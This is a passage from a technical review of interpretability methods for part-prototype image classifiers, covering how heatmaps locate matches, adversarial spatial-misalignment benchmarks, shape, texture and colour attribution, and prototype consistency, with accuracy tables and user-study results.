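Gautam and colleagues also imitated an attack by adding the square to 15 per cent of the training stop signs and labelling those as speed limits. The network then correctly classified only 1 per cent of stop signs with the square. The heatmaps suggested that a single speed limit prototype was responsible. Removing that prototype raised accuracy on these signs to 6.5 per cent, but retraining the final layer then lowered it to 2.5 per cent. PRP indicated that nearly all the speed limit prototypes reacted to the square.

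The accuracy figures are strong evidence because they do not depend on any display. They show that someone who used the heatmaps to choose which prototypes to remove would have left the fault in place. PRP could reveal the fault, but removing prototypes could not repair it, since almost all of them were affected. Gautam and colleagues instead used the PRP maps to sort the training images into those with and without the square. Their best clustering method sorted every image correctly when half of the stop signs had the square. The network can then be retrained on the images without the square.

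### Replacing the rectangle with an outline

A rectangle can mislead even when the heatmap is correct, because it encloses everything between the bright areas. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) show an example where the bright areas lie on the background around an animal. The rectangle also includes the animal, so a viewer would think the prototype represents the animal. For their tests with human viewers, they instead outlined the area with an activation above 70 per cent, which leaves the animal out.

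On a bird with two matching wings, an outline would likewise trace the wings separately and leave out the body between them.

However, the outline follows the upsampled map, so it has the same errors. If the map is bright over a branch while the score comes from the bird beside it, the outline encloses the branch. Even in the example from Davoodi and colleagues, we can't tell from the heatmap what the prototype responded to, because the animal's pixels may well lie within the receptive fields of the background positions around it. If the score did come from the animal, the rectangle would be more accurate than the outline, though only by accident. An outline is a better way to draw a map that someone has already traced through the filters, but the tracing is still necessary.

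### Changing what lies outside the rectangle

Most viewers will assume that nothing outside the rectangle affected the score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test this assumption in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They define spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that can be made by altering only the pixels outside the marked region. This change is zero if the rectangle marks the right region.

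For each test photograph, they take the highest-scoring prototype and draw a rectangle around the top 10 per cent of upsampled values. An algorithm then alters the pixels outside the rectangle in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the score as much as possible. Afterwards, they measure how far the rectangle has moved (the share of the old and new rectangles' combined area that lies in only one of them), how much the score has fallen and how many photographs the network still classifies correctly.

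They also changed the training in two ways to reduce the misalignment. One change covers random rectangles in the training photographs with grey or noise. The other passes each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the marked region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The table shows results for four networks on bird photographs, before and after the most successful combination of these changes. Of the four networks, TesNet compares vectors by projecting one onto the other instead of measuring their distance, and ProtoPool lets several species share a prototype.

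| Network | Training | Rectangle moved | Score fell | Accuracy before and after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | original | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| | changed | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | original | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| | changed | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | original | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| | changed | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
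| ProtoTree | original | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| | changed | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |

All four networks fail the test with their original training. Changing pixels that the display presents as irrelevant lowers ProtoPNet's highest score by almost a quarter and makes one in nine of its correct classifications wrong. The score falls by only 7.0 per cent in a version built on VGG16, which has a smaller receptive field.

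The benchmark measures the worst case, because its algorithm searches for the most harmful alteration and can exploit weaknesses that ordinary photographs never trigger. A fall of 24 per cent therefore does not mean that the background normally supplies 24 per cent of the score. ProtoPNet's similarity formula also exaggerates small changes near a perfect match. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet does better mainly because it measures similarity differently, since removing its special training terms had little effect.

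The changed training reduces accuracy only slightly at moderate settings, but too strong a penalty can reduce it more. With the penalty at its highest setting, ProtoTree's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 72.4 per cent. Covering random rectangles adds almost no training time, while the second pass lengthens training by about 40 per cent on average. The changes helped ProtoPool very little.

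### Networks with smaller receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues' Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Network (PixPNet) cuts off a standard network at an earlier layer, so that each latent patch can depend only on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. An algorithm then calculates exactly which pixels can influence each latent patch, and the display shows this region instead of an upsampled rectangle. In the heatmap, every pixel takes the highest score of any latent patch whose receptive field includes it.

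PixPNet guarantees that no pixel outside the displayed region affected the match, but accuracy falls as the region shrinks. With VGG13 cut after its fourth pooling layer, each latent patch depends on at most 76 by 76 pixels, on average 9.7 per cent of the image, and PixPNet classifies 75.3 per cent of uncropped birds correctly. With VGG16 cut after the fifth pooling layer, the average region grows to 52.5 per cent of the image and accuracy rises to 79.8 per cent. The most accurate version reaches 81.8 per cent, but its receptive field covers the whole image, so the guarantee excludes no pixels. Even the smallest of these regions is larger than the 50 by 50 square that ProtoPNet displays in the best case, and the method does not show which pixels inside the region mattered.

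To compare displays, Carmichael and colleagues start from an image of random pixels and restore the original pixels in order of importance according to each display. They record how much of the image they must restore before the prototype's score returns to its original value. For the VGG13 version, this takes 13 per cent of the pixels with the new heatmap and 84 per cent with upsampling.

PRP's results in this test are mixed. On a shortened ResNet18, it needs 25 per cent of the pixels, compared with 97 per cent for upsampling and 4 per cent for the new heatmap. On a shortened ResNet50, it needs all the pixels, compared with 98 per cent for upsampling and 73 per cent for the new heatmap, and it also recovers less of the score along the way than upsampling does. Gautam and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their traffic signs and found PRP clearly better than upsampling. PRP's advantage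 therefore seems to depend on the network, so a display that did well on one network needs to be tested again on another.

### Tracing in methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still assume that a match at a grid position comes from the corresponding place in the image. *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, from March 2026, states that the best-matching grid position "precisely localizes the semantic part in the input". *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) presents a network that predicts named visual attributes before it predicts a class. The paper checks whether the network's prototypes find the right places by converting grid positions to image coordinates by interpolation and testing whether they fall inside hand-drawn boxes. Most of the best-matching positions do, but this cannot show that the pixels inside the box produced the match. By contrast, *Comprehensive Evaluation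 of Prototype Neural Networks* uses PRP for all three networks it compares.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) rejects both crops and upsampled heatmaps as approximations and introduces a network in which the pixel contributions add up exactly. The network classifies images using only learned vectors, called concepts, rather than prototypes copied from training images. A sparse autoencoder describes each latent patch as a combination of a few concepts, typically at most 16 or 32 out of 8,192 or 16,384. To show what a concept represents, FaCT displays the images that activate it most, with the contributing pixels highlighted.

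The exact sums come from a special kind of layer called B-cos. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, it computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and B is a fixed setting. Once the input is known, the cosine is just a number, so the layer multiplies each input value by a known weight and adds up the results. A chain of such layers does the same. The activation of a concept therefore equals a sum of pixel contributions, with nothing left over, and the total for a class equals a sum of concept contributions.

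This precision lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same B-cos networks without concepts. It also requires a network made of B-cos layers and training the autoencoder separately, on up to 170 gigabytes of stored latent patches for each layer. In a study with 38 volunteers, the pixel maps made some concepts easier to interpret. Volunteers rated early-layer concepts that had scored 2.5 or less out of 5 from the images alone about half a point higher on average when the maps were added. Some increase would be expected even without the maps, because these concepts were selected for their low ratings.

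A viewer also cannot tell from an exact sum how the output would change if a pixel changed. Take a layer with B = 2, w = (1, 0) and an input of two pixels, (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first pixel contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0, which add up to the output. But if the second pixel changes from 4 to 0, the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 3. The map would leave this pixel blank, although changing it raises the output by two thirds.

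## Several visual properties in one patch

Even if a rectangle is in the right place and the pixels inside it produced the score, viewers can't tell which properties of those pixels mattered. A patch with a white pelican's head shows white feathers, an orange beak, the beak's long outline, the texture of the plumage and the contrast between the bird and its background. The network reduces all of this to a single score. If the patch beside it shows another white pelican, the two share all these properties, and the score could depend on any of them.

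The difference affects which new birds the prototype matches. If it responds to white feathers, it may also match a swan, and if it responds to the beak's outline, it may match a brown pelican. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure this ambiguity in ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They cite psychological research that found people judge similarity mainly by shape. Viewers will therefore tend to assume that a pelican prototype represents the shape of the beak, whether or not the network uses it.

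### No general rule about what networks use

Viewers could correct for their own habit if they knew that all networks favour some other property, and for several years that property seemed to be texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment behind this belief in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Geirhos and colleagues made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to name the one that supplied the shape.

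Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later disputed this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to identify the objects in such images. Their agreement on the textures was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A network's apparent preference may therefore partly reflect which of the two objects is still recognisable.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28 per cent with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small shapes. They conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape. With a modern training procedure, the same network kept 62 per cent in the 6 by 6 test. Networks for medical images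 relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Because reliance on each property varies with the training and the type of image, it has to be measured for the network in question, and ideally for each prototype.

### Changing one property and measuring the drop

Nauta and colleagues make five altered copies of each photograph, each with one property changed:

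- for contrast, they blend every pixel with the photograph's average grey;
- for saturation, they blend the photograph with its own greyscale version;
- for hue, they shift all the colours around the colour wheel;
- for shape, the first version of the paper cuts the photograph into 25 horizontal stripes and pushes the upper part of each stripe 5 to 10 pixels to the left or right;
- for texture, they run a denoising algorithm that smooths fine detail and mostly keeps outlines.

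The effects of changing two properties can't be compared if one change is drastic and the other is slight. In the revised version of the paper, Nauta and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each change until all five moved the training photographs by the same average distance in latent space. They kept this distance small so that the altered images stayed close to the training data.

The importance of a property for one photograph is the original similarity score minus the score after the change. If a hue shift lowers the similarity from 5 to 3, hue has an importance of 2 for that match. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these drops over the training photographs and weight each drop by the original similarity:

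global importance = sum of (similarity × drop) / sum of similarities

Here is a constructed example with three photographs and a change of hue:

| Photograph | Original similarity | After the change | Drop | Similarity × drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 8.5 | | 3 | 13 |

The weighted mean is 13 / 8.5, or about 1.53, while the plain mean is 3 / 3 = 1. Photograph C hardly matched the prototype to begin with, so its score could hardly fall. Its drop of zero is therefore no evidence about whether hue matters, and the weighting reduces its effect on the mean.

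However, the average covers all 5,994 training photographs, of which only about 30 show the prototype's own species. If those 30 had a similarity of 4 and all the others 0.5, the 30 good matches would supply only about 4 per cent of the total weight. A property could therefore be essential to every good match and still receive a low global score.

ProtoPNet's similarity formula exaggerates small changes near a perfect match, which also distorts the drops in score. With ε = 0.0001, an increase in squared distance from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the score by about 0.67, while an increase from 0.30 to 0.32 lowers it by only 0.05.

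### Red feet, striped eyes and green dots

Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet that classified 78.3 per cent of the cropped bird photographs correctly. Most of the global scores were positive, as expected if weakening a property usually makes a match worse. Contrast and saturation moderately influenced nearly all prototypes. The scores for shape, texture and especially hue varied much more, so these properties matter a lot to some prototypes and little to others.

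To a human viewer, four of the white pelican's prototypes look very similar. But when the network compared them with one test photograph, the match with the first depended mostly on shape and contrast, the matches with the second and fourth on hue, and the match with the third on texture. Someone who saw only the patches would probably think all four provided the same evidence.

In other cases, the obvious reading of a patch is wrong. The scores for one prototype patch, which shows webbed feet, indicate that hue matters most and shape matters little, although a viewer would expect the patch to match other birds with webbed feet. Nauta and colleagues found that its best matches among test photographs of other species were birds with red feet. A second patch shows a red eye, but its score for hue is rather low. Its best matches from other species include birds with black eyes. These matches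 share a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

The opposite problem arises when two patches look different to a person but the network rates them as highly similar. One green patch matched a patch of another colour on a bird of another species. Both patches have a dotted pattern, but a viewer would look for something green and conclude that the network had made a mistake. According to the scores, the match came from texture, contrast and saturation, and hue played no part.

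The check against other species is the best evidence for the scores on the feet and the eye because it doesn't depend on altered images, though it does rely on someone's judgement of what the matching birds have in common. Nauta and colleagues also selected these examples, so the examples show that misleading patches exist but not how common they are.

A global score can also mislead. Shape was the most important property for one prototype overall, but some test photographs matched it because of hue, texture or contrast. Someone who wants to understand the decision about a single photograph needs the 10,000 scores for that photograph, five for each prototype.

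Nauta and colleagues also used the scores to look for redundant prototypes. Among the 9,000 pairs of prototypes that belong to the same species, 63 were identical and another 93 lay very close together in latent space. Most of these 93 pairs had similar importance scores, which they take as a sign of redundancy. But two prototypes at nearly the same point have nearly the same distance to every photograph, altered or not, so their scores would usually be similar anyway.

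### How far to trust the scores

Each change affects the whole photograph, including the area outside the rectangle. Since a latent patch can depend on distant pixels, a drop in the score after a hue shift may come from the colour of the water behind the pelican. The method can't tell whether the water or the beak caused the drop.

Changing one property can also change another. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that denoising may alter shape slightly, and Burgert and colleagues measured this effect on 800 ImageNet photographs. The same type of denoising, at a higher setting, reduced their measure of texture by 29 per cent and their measure of shape by 20 per cent. Another smoothing method, the bilateral filter, reduced the texture measure by 48 per cent with the same loss of shape. A high score for texture may therefore partly reflect damaged outlines.

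Changing one property at a time can also miss properties that substitute for each other. For example, a prototype might match feet that are either red or webbed. If a bird has red webbed feet, changing only their hue or only their shape leaves the similarity high, because the other property still matches. Each property would then seem unimportant, even though removing both would eliminate the match.

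If the network generally reacts more strongly to hue than to contrast, adjusting the changes to equal strength weakens the hue shift until the average reactions are equal. The scores can then show that one prototype depends on hue more than others do, but they are a poor guide to whether the whole network depends more on hue than on contrast.

Equalising the changes in a different way can lead to a different conclusion. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which weakens shape. They matched the two by how much harder each made it to tell categories apart using a fixed set of simple image measurements. At matched levels, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that texture matters more than shape,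 the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found. However, Jiang and colleagues also used a smooth warp instead of shuffled pieces. This choice of distortion probably explains part of the reversal, because even at one pair of unmatched settings the networks kept less accuracy after blurring (68.3 per cent on average) than after warping (72.3 per cent).

One statistical result in the paper by Nauta and colleagues contradicts the claim it is meant to support. To show that the global scores are stable, they calculated them once from the training photographs and once from the test photographs, then compared the two sets with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have the same average. They report no significant difference, with p-values below "3.5^-11". Read literally, this is about one in a million, which is strong evidence that the averages differ, so either the number or the conclusion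 must be wrong. With 2,000 prototypes, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the scores may still be stable enough to use. But equal averages would not prove stability, because individual prototypes could change a lot while the average stayed the same. Comparing each prototype's two scores would be a better test.

Nauta and colleagues did not test the scores with users. They argue that people's opinions about which properties matter would reveal human perception rather than the network's. This is a good reason not to check the scores' correctness against such opinions, but it does not establish whether someone who sees the scores can predict the network's behaviour better than someone who sees only the patches.

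### Separating colour inside the network

A score for hue also doesn't tell viewers which colour the prototype responds to. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025), in *LucidPPN*, raise this objection and propose a part-prototype network that processes colour separately from the start. It has two branches:

1. The first branch receives a grey version of the photograph, in which each pixel's brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A convolutional network turns it into a grid of 28 by 28 positions. For every prototype, the branch gives each position a score between 0 and 1 for shape and texture.
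2. The second branch receives the colour photograph, shrunk to the same grid, so that each position holds a single colour. It scores each position separately and can't detect any pattern that extends over several positions.
3. LucidPPN multiplies the two scores at each position and keeps the highest product for each prototype. A species' total is the average over its prototypes.

In one example from Pach and colleagues, the network classifies a photograph of a lazuli bunting, a small blue and orange songbird:

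| Prototype | Shape and texture | Colour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The average is 0.86. The network multiplies the scores, so the product is high only when both scores are high. If the first prototype's colour score were 0.1, its product would be only 0.09, and a viewer could see that the shape fits and the colour doesn't.

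LucidPPN also assigns each prototype to a part of the object, so that, for example, the first prototype of every species represents the head. It uses PDiscoNet, a separate network that learns to divide objects into parts without part labels. Training minimises the sum of the mismatch between prototypes and parts (multiplied by 1.4), the classification error of the grey branch alone and the classification error of both branches together. Including the grey branch's own error makes that branch learn as much as it can without colour.

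The display for each prototype consists of five grey patches, a bar of matching colours and five patches in colour, all from the training photographs that match best. LucidPPN has no projection step, so these patches need not match the prototype exactly. For birds, 61 per cent of the patches have a combined score above 0.9. An additional training term raises this share to 95 per cent but slightly reduces accuracy.

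### The price in accuracy

The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network classifies correctly. PIP-Net is a part-prototype network from 2023 that doesn't separate colour. The last column shows a version of LucidPPN with a single branch that receives the photograph in colour.

| Photographs | ProtoPNet | PIP-Net | LucidPPN | Single branch in colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 79.2 | 84.3 | 81.5 | 86.6 |
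| Cars | 86.1 | 88.2 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| Dogs | 77.4 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 82.7 |
| Flowers | 92.1 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.6 |

LucidPPN is competitive with the other part-prototype networks, partly because it uses a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt. When Pach and colleagues built it on the older ResNet50, its accuracy on birds fell to 75.5 per cent. The single-branch version is the fairest baseline for measuring the effect of the separation, because it shares the rest of the design. Compared with that version, the separation lowers accuracy by 5.1 percentage points for birds and only 0.3 for cars.

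In a separate comparison on birds, the grey branch alone reached 80.4 per cent and the full LucidPPN 81.8 per cent, so colour added 1.4 points. The single-branch version is about 6 points better than the grey branch, so most of the benefit of colour seems to come from combinations that LucidPPN can't represent, such as a thin yellow stripe above a dark eye. Colour added nothing on cars, as expected, since the same model comes in many colours.

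Pach and colleagues also randomly rotated the hues of the bird photographs while keeping each pixel's brightness the same. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9 to 53.0 per cent and LucidPPN's from 81.9 to 71.7 per cent. The grey branch stayed at 80.3 per cent because its input had not changed. In another test, they turned red cardinals yellow or indigo. In 34 cases, LucidPPN recognised the cardinal and the single-branch version did not, while the reverse happened once. This robustness is useful if the lighting distorts colours. But when species differ mainly in colour, a network that gives colour less weight underuses real evidence.

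### What viewers learned from the separated display

Pach and colleagues ran two studies with paid online workers. In the first, 90 people answered 10 questions each, with 30 people assigned to each of three networks. Each question showed a bird photograph and the prototypes of the network's two most probable species, without any scores, and asked which species the network chose. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

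| Display | Correct predictions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 60.0% | 18.1 |
| LucidPPN | 67.9% | 16.9 |
| Single branch in colour | 69.9% | 12.8 |

LucidPPN did better than PIP-Net in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction (p = 0.044). A two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. More importantly, the single-branch version did at least as well without separating colour. Pach and colleagues therefore attribute most of the improvement to the fixed assignment of prototypes to parts, which lets people compare one head with another.

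The questions also used only photographs that the networks had classified correctly, so a participant could answer by identifying the bird's species, without understanding how the network classified it.

The second study tested the separation. Forty workers answered 10 questions each. In each question, they saw one LucidPPN prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how much colour influenced the network's prediction. In nearly half of the questions, colour was decisive, meaning LucidPPN was right but its grey branch alone would have been wrong. In the others, both were right.

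Separating the properties in the picture did not by itself help workers judge the influence of colour. Those who saw the grey patches, the colour bar and the coloured patches were correct 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With the scores for shape and colour added, accuracy rose to 60.9 per cent (p = 0.016). Part of the difficulty may lie in the task. Each question showed a randomly chosen prototype, but the correct answer depended on the decision as a whole, so colour may have mattered for a different prototype from the one shown.

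### What LucidPPN leaves mixed

Pach and colleagues acknowledge that LucidPPN can't separate shape from texture or contrast. For the red eye that really stood for stripes, it could show that the eye's colour was unimportant, but not whether the network responded to the outline of the eye or to the stripes around it.

The separation of colour is also incomplete, because a grey photograph still shows which areas are light and which are dark. On a scale from 0 to 255, pure yellow becomes a grey of 226 and pure blue a grey of 29, so a yellow stripe on a blue head remains clearly visible. The grey branch can also distinguish a white bird from a black one, which most viewers would call a difference in colour. The colour branch receives brightness too, so the two branches overlap. Pach and colleagues removed this overlap by giving the colour branch only hue, and accuracy on birds hardly changed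 (81.1 instead of 81.5 per cent).

Splitting shape from texture would be harder because researchers define them differently. Kim and colleagues define texture as a repeating pattern and shape as non-repeating structure. Burgert and colleagues also count fine surface detail as texture. A single stripe through a bird's eye would be shape under the first definition but could be texture under the second.

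Some networks without prototypes try to separate shape, texture and color fully. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) describes one that cuts the object out of its background and then makes a separate input for each property. The shape input keeps the object's outline and depth, and the texture input joins four randomly chosen pieces of the object. Some shape may remain in the texture input, since a piece of spotted plumage, for example, still contains the outlines of the spots.

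### Measuring afterwards or separating by design

Nauta and colleagues' method works with any trained part-prototype network and leaves its accuracy unchanged. It covers five properties, and a user could add more. It needs five extra passes through the network for every photograph, and the results depend on how someone chose to weaken each property. LucidPPN needs no altered images, because it uses its two scores to calculate the prediction. However, users have to train a new network and accept lower accuracy on some tasks, and the scores only separate colour from everything else.

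The two kinds of score also measure different things. A drop after a hue shift estimates how much the match depends on hue. A LucidPPN colour score of 0.9 means that the colour fits well, but the prediction might have been the same without it. To check whether colour changed the prediction, Pach and colleagues had to compare the full network's prediction with the grey branch's, as they did to set the correct answers for their second study.

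Users could also combine the methods by applying the shape and texture changes to LucidPPN's grey branch. They would then not need to estimate the effect of colour, and would use the altered images only to separate the properties that LucidPPN leaves together. The results would still depend on how strong each change is, and denoising would still damage some outlines.

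## When one prototype responds to several things

Even a patch that showed only one property, such as a plain red crown, would not reveal whether its prototype also responds to something else. The same vector might match the crown in some photographs and the wing in others. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) defines a prototype as inconsistent if its strongest matches include at least two separate groups of patches, each with a distinct visual feature and at least Q members, where Q is set to 2. A prototype with six heads and four wings among its ten best matches would be inconsistent, while one with nine heads and one wing would not.

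When a prototype responds to several things, showing it as a single patch hides the inconsistency. Projection replaces the prototype with one latent patch, so the picture shows either a head or a wing, even if the prototype responds to both. If the picture shows a head and the prototype later matches a wing, the viewer may dismiss the match as an error or find a likeness that did not cause the match.

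In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues describe how training could produce a prototype that responds to several things. They sorted clip-art pictures of two children into two classes, one of pictures with a sun or a dog and one of pictures with neither. A person would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog, but ProtoPNet's cluster cost only requires every picture to have some latent patch close to a prototype of its own class. If the filters turn suns and dogs into nearly the same vector, one prototype satisfies the cost and separates the classes perfectly.

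Similar species can add to the problem. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) shows a ProtoPNet prototype of the chipping sparrow that tends to match the wing. The field sparrow's wing is almost identical, but training penalises a match there, so the prototype has to match one wing and not the other.

### ProtoPNet's evidence for a single meaning

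Chen and colleagues state that the patches nearest to a prototype generally share a single meaning. Their three examples are prototypes whose nearest patches show the heads of black-footed albatrosses, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers and the feet of gulls. Three examples from a network with 2,000 prototypes can't establish a general pattern. Chen and colleagues chose not to measure how generally this holds, because the existing collection of labelled visual concepts did not suit bird species.

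ProtoPNet can automatically remove a prototype whose nearest training patches come from several species, because such a prototype usually represents background. However, a prototype that matches both the heads and the wings of a single species would pass this check.

Nauta and colleagues later checked each prototype's ten nearest patches against the body parts recorded in the bird collection. They placed a square of 32 by 32 pixels at each match and noted which part's centre lay inside. A prototype's purity is the share of its ten squares that contain the same part. ProtoPNet's average purity was 0.44 on training photographs and 0.46 on test photographs, so on average, fewer than five of the ten squares contained the same part. The squares may explain some of this, because a misplaced square can miss the part that produced the match, and a prototype for a wing stripe may match far from the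 recorded centre of the wing.

Huang and colleagues' consistency score uses all the test photographs of a prototype's species, not just the strongest matches. In each photograph, they draw a box of fixed size around the highest point of the prototype's upsampled similarity map. The prototype counts as consistent if the same body part lies inside the box in a large enough share of the photographs. If the required share is 80 per cent, for example, the box must contain that part in at least 24 of 30 photographs.

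Carretero and colleagues list 28.3 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes as consistent, while *This Looks Distinctly Like That* gives 56.0 per cent for ProtoPNet on the same bird collection. Differences in the underlying network or the image size may explain the gap. Consistency scores are therefore useful only for comparing networks tested under the same conditions. By either figure, a large share of prototypes do not consistently match one body part.

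### Showing every patch within a radius

If one patch can hide an inconsistency, an obvious remedy is to show more of them. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, do this with ProtoConcepts, a modification that works with several part-prototype networks. It turns each prototype from a point in latent space into a ball with a centre and a radius r. The similarity score depends on the squared distance d² from a latent patch to the centre, but it can't exceed a limit set by r:

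similarity = the smaller of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

With r = 0.02 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is about 3.9. Latent patches at squared distances of 0.001 and 0.02 both score 3.9, while one at 0.3 scores 1.5, as it would in ProtoPNet. The network gives the same score to every patch inside the ball, so each training patch there is an equally valid picture of the prototype. ProtoConcepts can therefore skip projection and show several patches.

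This requires a new cluster cost, which pulls each photograph towards the k nearest prototypes of its species instead of only the nearest one, and a penalty on r², which keeps the balls small. After training, Ma and colleagues remove every prototype whose ball contains no training patch, then retrain the final layer.

The first change matters a great deal. In a version built on ProtoPool, which starts with 202 prototypes, only 50 had any patches to show when k was 1, and removing the others lowered accuracy on birds from 85.2 to 67.7 per cent. With k = 10, 188 prototypes had patches and accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent. The starting radius has a similar effect:

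| Starting radius | Prototypes with patches | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 61 | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| 4.5 | 188 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| 5.0 | 202 | 85.2% | 85.0% |

Ma and colleagues warn that a ball that is too large will contain patches with too many different meanings. Neither column of accuracy figures shows how large a ball can be before this happens. All patches inside the ball get the same score, but they can look nothing alike.

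In Ma and colleagues' example of a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displays a patch with a red throat, which suggests that the prototype represents the throat. The patches from ProtoConcepts suggest that its prototype covers more than the throat, including the grey head and the transition to a white breast. They rule out the throat-only reading without establishing another. For a yellow-headed blackbird, one prototype's patches mostly show a yellow head and a black body, but one shows a bird with red and white stripes. Ma and colleagues consider this useful because an analyst who sees the odd patch can decide not to trust the prototype. However, they trained ProtoPNet and ProtoConcepts separately, so the extra patches can't show what ProtoPNet's own prototype represents.

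Ma and colleagues also tested the display with paid online workers. For ten randomly chosen test photographs, they showed workers the prototypes of the network's two most probable species and asked which species it had predicted. Workers were correct 62.1 per cent of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), though it rests on only ten photographs. Workers did not have to say what any prototype represented, so they could have scored higher with ProtoConcepts without interpreting any prototype correctly.

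### Training on altered views

ProtoConcepts can expose a mixed prototype but, unlike PIP-Net, has no training step aimed at preventing one. PIP-Net's convolutional network outputs one number per prototype at each grid position, and a softmax function scales the numbers at each position so that they add up to 1. Each number indicates how strongly the patch at that position belongs to one prototype. PIP-Net has no separate reference vectors to compare with the patch, so the filter that computes each number serves as the prototype.

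Nauta and colleagues first train these filters without species names. They make two altered views of each photograph, using changes after which a person would still consider the two alike. If z′ and z″ are the lists for the same patch in the two views, the alignment loss is

loss = −log(z′ · z″)

averaged over all positions, where the dot stands for multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the products. With only two prototypes, the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a product of 0.74 and a loss of 0.30. If the second list were (0.2, 0.8), the product would be 0.26 and the loss 1.35. Two lists of (0.5, 0.5) agree perfectly but still have a loss of 0.69. The loss reaches zero only when both views assign the patch entirely to the same prototype.

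A network could achieve this trivially by assigning every patch to one prototype. A second loss prevents that by requiring each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of training images. Beyond that, the loss doesn't depend on how often a prototype appears, because something like sky is naturally more common than a beak. After 10 passes through the data, Nauta and colleagues add the species names and train the whole network for another 60.

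However, the alignment loss compares a patch only with an altered copy of itself. If PIP-Net assigned every sun and every dog to the same prototype, both views of each picture would still match, and the loss would be zero. The second loss would not penalize this either, as long as the remaining prototypes appeared somewhere. PIP-Net's training therefore encourages each prototype to have a single meaning but can't guarantee it.

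The measurements still show a clear improvement. The table compares the purity of the ten best patches with the consistency scores that Carretero and colleagues list. ProtoPShare is a version of ProtoPNet that merges similar prototypes.

| Network | Purity on test photographs | Consistent prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 | 28.3% |
| ProtoTree | 0.14 | 16.4% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.43 | 9.9% |
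| ProtoPool | 0.36 | 35.7% |
| PIP-Net | 0.93 | 49.8% |

PIP-Net leads in purity partly because it uses a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt. With ResNet50, which the other four used for this test, its purity was 0.65. That still beats ProtoPNet on the same network, so ConvNeXt alone does not explain the result. ProtoTree's figures are probably too low, because its matches often seem to lie off the bird only when upsampling is used to locate them.

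PIP-Net's two scores differ because they cover different matches. A prototype's ten strongest matches nearly always show the same body part. The consistency score covers all the test photographs of a species, and across these only about half of the prototypes consistently match a single part. This score is stricter than it needs to be, because it includes photographs in which the part is hidden and the prototype hardly responds. It still shows that the ten strongest matches can be a poor guide to the rest.

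Nauta and colleagues did not report a user study in their main paper. In the later study by Pach and colleagues, people who saw PIP-Net's prototypes predicted its choices somewhat better than chance.

### Letting users split a prototype

Purity depends only on body parts, so ten heads in ten different colours would receive a perfect score. Michalski and colleagues leave the judgement to users instead. Their method, YoursProtoP, starts with a trained PIP-Net and splits any prototype that a user considers inconsistent:

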